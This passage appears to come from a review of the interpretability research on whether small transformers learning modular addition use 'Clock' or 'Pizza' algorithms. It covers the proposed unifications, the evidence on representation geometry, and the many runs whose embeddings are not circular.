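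Away from the boundary, the architecture largely determines which algorithm a network learns. Near it, the seed probably decides the outcome in some runs, but the experiment can't show how often. Every run had its own randomly chosen attention rate, so Zhong and colleagues never repeated a setting with several seeds. The closest they came was at width 1,024 with normal attention, where they found a clear Pizza after several tries, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They don't report what the other attempts learned, but the need for several tries suggests that not every seed gives a Pizza at this setting.

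Dividing runs strictly into Clock and Pizza may be too simple. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two methods, for example by using the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. A run can also change during training. In a network with normal attention, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early and gradually faded.

### One abstract algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the first reply, describes both methods as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that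 meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

A neuron whose weights follow a wave can provide a similar clue. Modulo 66, a wave with a frequency of 11 has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, no frequency groups the numbers this exactly. But a wave with a frequency of 11 still has similar values at 0, 6, 12, 55 and 61, because they are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset, by analogy with the exact cosets that Stander and colleagues found in networks that multiply permutations. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different approximate coset, and adding the scores singles out the number that belongs to all of them.

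They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. For $m$ random frequencies, the right answer's score exceeds every other by more than $\delta m$, with a probability of at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and eight are enough for 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The calculation uses the Clock formula, however. It ignores the factor that makes some of the Pizza's scores small, so it doesn't show that the same number of frequencies is enough for both.

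To test the broader claim, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers and many settings. They replaced the input to each first-layer neuron with the best-fitting pair of waves, one for each number being added. In most cases, the networks still got every answer right. In deeper transformers, some neurons in later layers also needed a wave that depends on the sum of the two numbers.

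This is good evidence that the networks share a strategy, but they could still carry it out in two different ways. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different Pizza and Clock circuits could compute the same features. They compare their algorithm to a standard graph search algorithm, which one programmer might write with a linked list and another with a queue. Their description is also broad enough to fit nearly any network whose neurons follow waves.

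### The same disc in both architectures

The second reply, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It argues that the Clock does not occur in practice, and that networks with normal attention build the same disc of midpoints as those with constant attention.

Their theorem concerns the inputs to all first-layer neurons with the same frequency. It assumes that each of these neurons receives one wave for each number, with equal strength:

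$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R)$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers on the circle, and $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are the neuron's phases for them. The theorem also assumes that both phases follow the same probability distribution, since the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, and that they are not limited to a few fixed values. Then there are two possibilities:

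- If the two phases of each neuron are equal, the inputs to the neurons form a disc, described by the two coordinates $\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b$.
- Otherwise, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs all four coordinates $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$.

The proof of the first case is short. If both phases equal $\phi$, then

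$$N(a,b) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

So every neuron receives a mixture of the same two coordinates, which are twice those of the Pizza's midpoint. In the Clock, the neurons would instead receive a wave in $\theta_a + \theta_b$. The theorem's assumptions rule this out, so the case against the Clock depends on whether neurons in real networks have the assumed form.

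The most direct evidence comes from the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took a group of neurons with the same frequency from each network and looked for the directions in which their inputs varied most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation and the inputs formed a disc, so the supposed Clock looked almost identical to the Pizza.

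They then trained four types of network, with 703 of each according to the appendix: transformers with constant attention, transformers with normal attention, networks without attention that add the embeddings, and networks without attention that place them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most. A neuron whose two phases are equal responds most when the two numbers are the same. In both kinds of transformer, the recorded numbers were the same or nearly the same for most neurons, whereas in networks that place the embeddings side by side, the difference between them varied widely.

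A third test counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in each representation. A disc has one piece and no loops or cavities, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and one cavity. Across 100 seeds for each network type and depth, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles after that. Networks that place the embeddings side by side had a torus first and then a circle. The method is poor at detecting small holes, so some of the later discs may be rings.

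### What the reply leaves unexplained

The two kinds of transformer still differ on the measures that Zhong and colleagues proposed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed both measures for their own networks and calculated how far apart the distributions were, with 0 meaning that they are identical:

| What the distributions describe | Constant and normal attention | Normal attention and embeddings side by side |
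|---|---|---|
| Pair of numbers that activates each neuron most | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.24 |

In the first two rows, the gap between the two kinds of transformer is about a fifth of the gap in the last column, but in the third row it is nearly two-thirds. The paper concludes that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics", which doesn't fit the result for gradient symmetricity.

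The same experiment also weakens the original case for the Clock. Networks that place the embeddings side by side have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like an extreme Clock, but they have no attention to multiply with. These values therefore can't show that a network uses attention to add angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that both measures mainly detect whether neurons have different phases for the two numbers. They also found that networks with normal attention and identical settings varied widely on both measures. This is better evidence of a seed effect than the original sweep, but the variation looks more like a continuous range than a choice between two methods.

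Zhong and colleagues found that the example Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the two numbers. This is hard to explain if the network only has a disc, because with a single circle, a disc should fail for numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The network's representation may include more than the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that in networks with normal attention, some first-layer neurons also respond to a wave in the sum of the two numbers, the signal the Clock would produce by multiplication. They describe attention as a weak source of this multiplication.

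Even this weak signal could determine the answer for opposite numbers, because the disc's coordinates are zero for them. A network might then use the Pizza for most pairs and the Clock for those that the Pizza can't handle. Nobody seems to have tested this. One could do so by keeping only one circle, removing the additional wave from the neurons' inputs, and checking whether accuracy falls for nearly opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues kept all the circles when they replaced neurons' inputs with simple waves, which doesn't settle the question because the other circles could make up for the loss.

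The new networks may also have been more likely to become Pizzas. They had twice as many neurons relative to the size of their vectors as the original transformers, and much weaker weight decay. According to the original explanation of the boundary, stronger linear layers favour the Pizza. This objection doesn't apply to the disc in the released Clock network, but that analysis covers only one group of neurons in one network.

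### Whether two algorithms are the same depends on the level of description

Part of the dispute is about facts, such as whether networks with normal attention depend on multiplication. The rest is about how much detail to use when describing an algorithm, which also affects whether two models count as sharing a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows that the level of detail has to be specified. If any level is allowed, two models that give the same outputs always share an algorithm, because both fit the least informative description possible, a single step from input to output.

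The Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm in the sense that both combine waves of a few frequencies. The evidence so far suggests that the neurons' inputs also form largely the same shape in both. But the example networks differ in how their scores depend on the difference between the two numbers, so they fail on different sums when a circle is missing. The claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that both architectures implement the same algorithm is therefore too strong, although the original picture of two separate methods probably exaggerates the difference.

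Sun and Toneva also propose a test that doesn't require describing the algorithms first. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then compare the models' internal representations. If a model is as similar to the other model's variants as to its own, the two count as having the same algorithm. They tried this on transformers they had built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average score was 0.43 among four methods that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and two methods that look for duplicates. A graded score like this seems to suit the Clock and the Pizza better than a yes-or-no answer.

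Before using the test on modular addition, one would have to relabel the numbers so that the two networks' circles match. The test checks whether one model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's, and waves of different frequencies are not linear transformations of each other. Without the relabelling, two Pizza networks with different key frequencies could therefore fail the test.

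Researchers have not settled whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as using the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that several algorithms can solve one task, but also mentions the proposed unification.

### Most of the original runs had no clear circles

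Researchers debating the Clock and the Pizza have mostly ignored a larger difference between runs, which is whether the embeddings are circular at all. Only 34.31% of the accurate one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings. The share was lower in deeper models, at 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. In some of the networks without circular embeddings, the numbers lay along a line or a twisting three-dimensional curve. These networks also got every held-out sum right, but Zhong and colleagues left them out of the main comparison and didn't work out how they add.

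Some networks classified as non-circular may have circles. Zhong and colleagues took the four directions in which a network's embeddings vary most, measured how well a single wave fitted each one, and counted the network as circular if the average fit was at least 99.5%. If two circles are almost the same size, these directions can be mixtures of both, and a network made entirely of circles would then fail the test. The true share of circular networks is therefore probably higher than 34.31%, but the lines and curves suggest that other solutions exist too.

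Experiments on smaller networks give better evidence that the seed can determine whether the embeddings form circles or other shapes. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained networks with constant attention to add modulo 17, using two-dimensional embeddings, which can be plotted directly. Muşat trained 100 networks from different starting weights at each of four strengths of weight decay. From the weakest decay to the strongest, circles formed in 0, 1, 12 and 18 of the 100 networks. Most of the others formed grids, often with irregularities.

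Unlike the Pizza, a regular grid lets the network recognise the answer from the position of the summed embeddings, because pairs with the same answer have sums in the same places. On a circle, the sums for one answer lie along a line through the centre. Muşat suggests that weight decay favours circles because small weights and biases make the neurons respond more to direction than to exact position. To test this, Muşat simulated the embeddings as particles that attract and repel one another. Strengthening the force that lines up sums with the same answer raised the number of circles from 0 to 56 out of 100.

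At the three settings where both circles and grids formed, the small networks with circles averaged 60% to 77% accuracy on new sums, while the other networks averaged 35% to 52%. These results don't show that a grid can solve the task perfectly. The non-circular transformers in the earlier experiment had perfect accuracy, so they must either have better versions of such structures or use something else.

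Both replies rely on a theory that doesn't cover such networks, because it assumes that each neuron follows a wave in each number. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the same assumption when measuring phases in their trained networks, so their measurements can't show how often it fails. The fits by McCracken and colleagues are a better test, and they suggest that wave-shaped neurons are normal across many settings. But nobody seems to have applied these fits to the non-circular networks from the original study.

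More recent theory has the same gap. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why a network might arrange its numbers in a circle instead of spreading them over many dimensions. In their account, the output weights form a circle first, and the embeddings then line up with it. But this account starts from output weights that already lie in a plane and treats circles as the regular outcome of training, so it can't explain why the seed led most of Muşat's networks to a grid.
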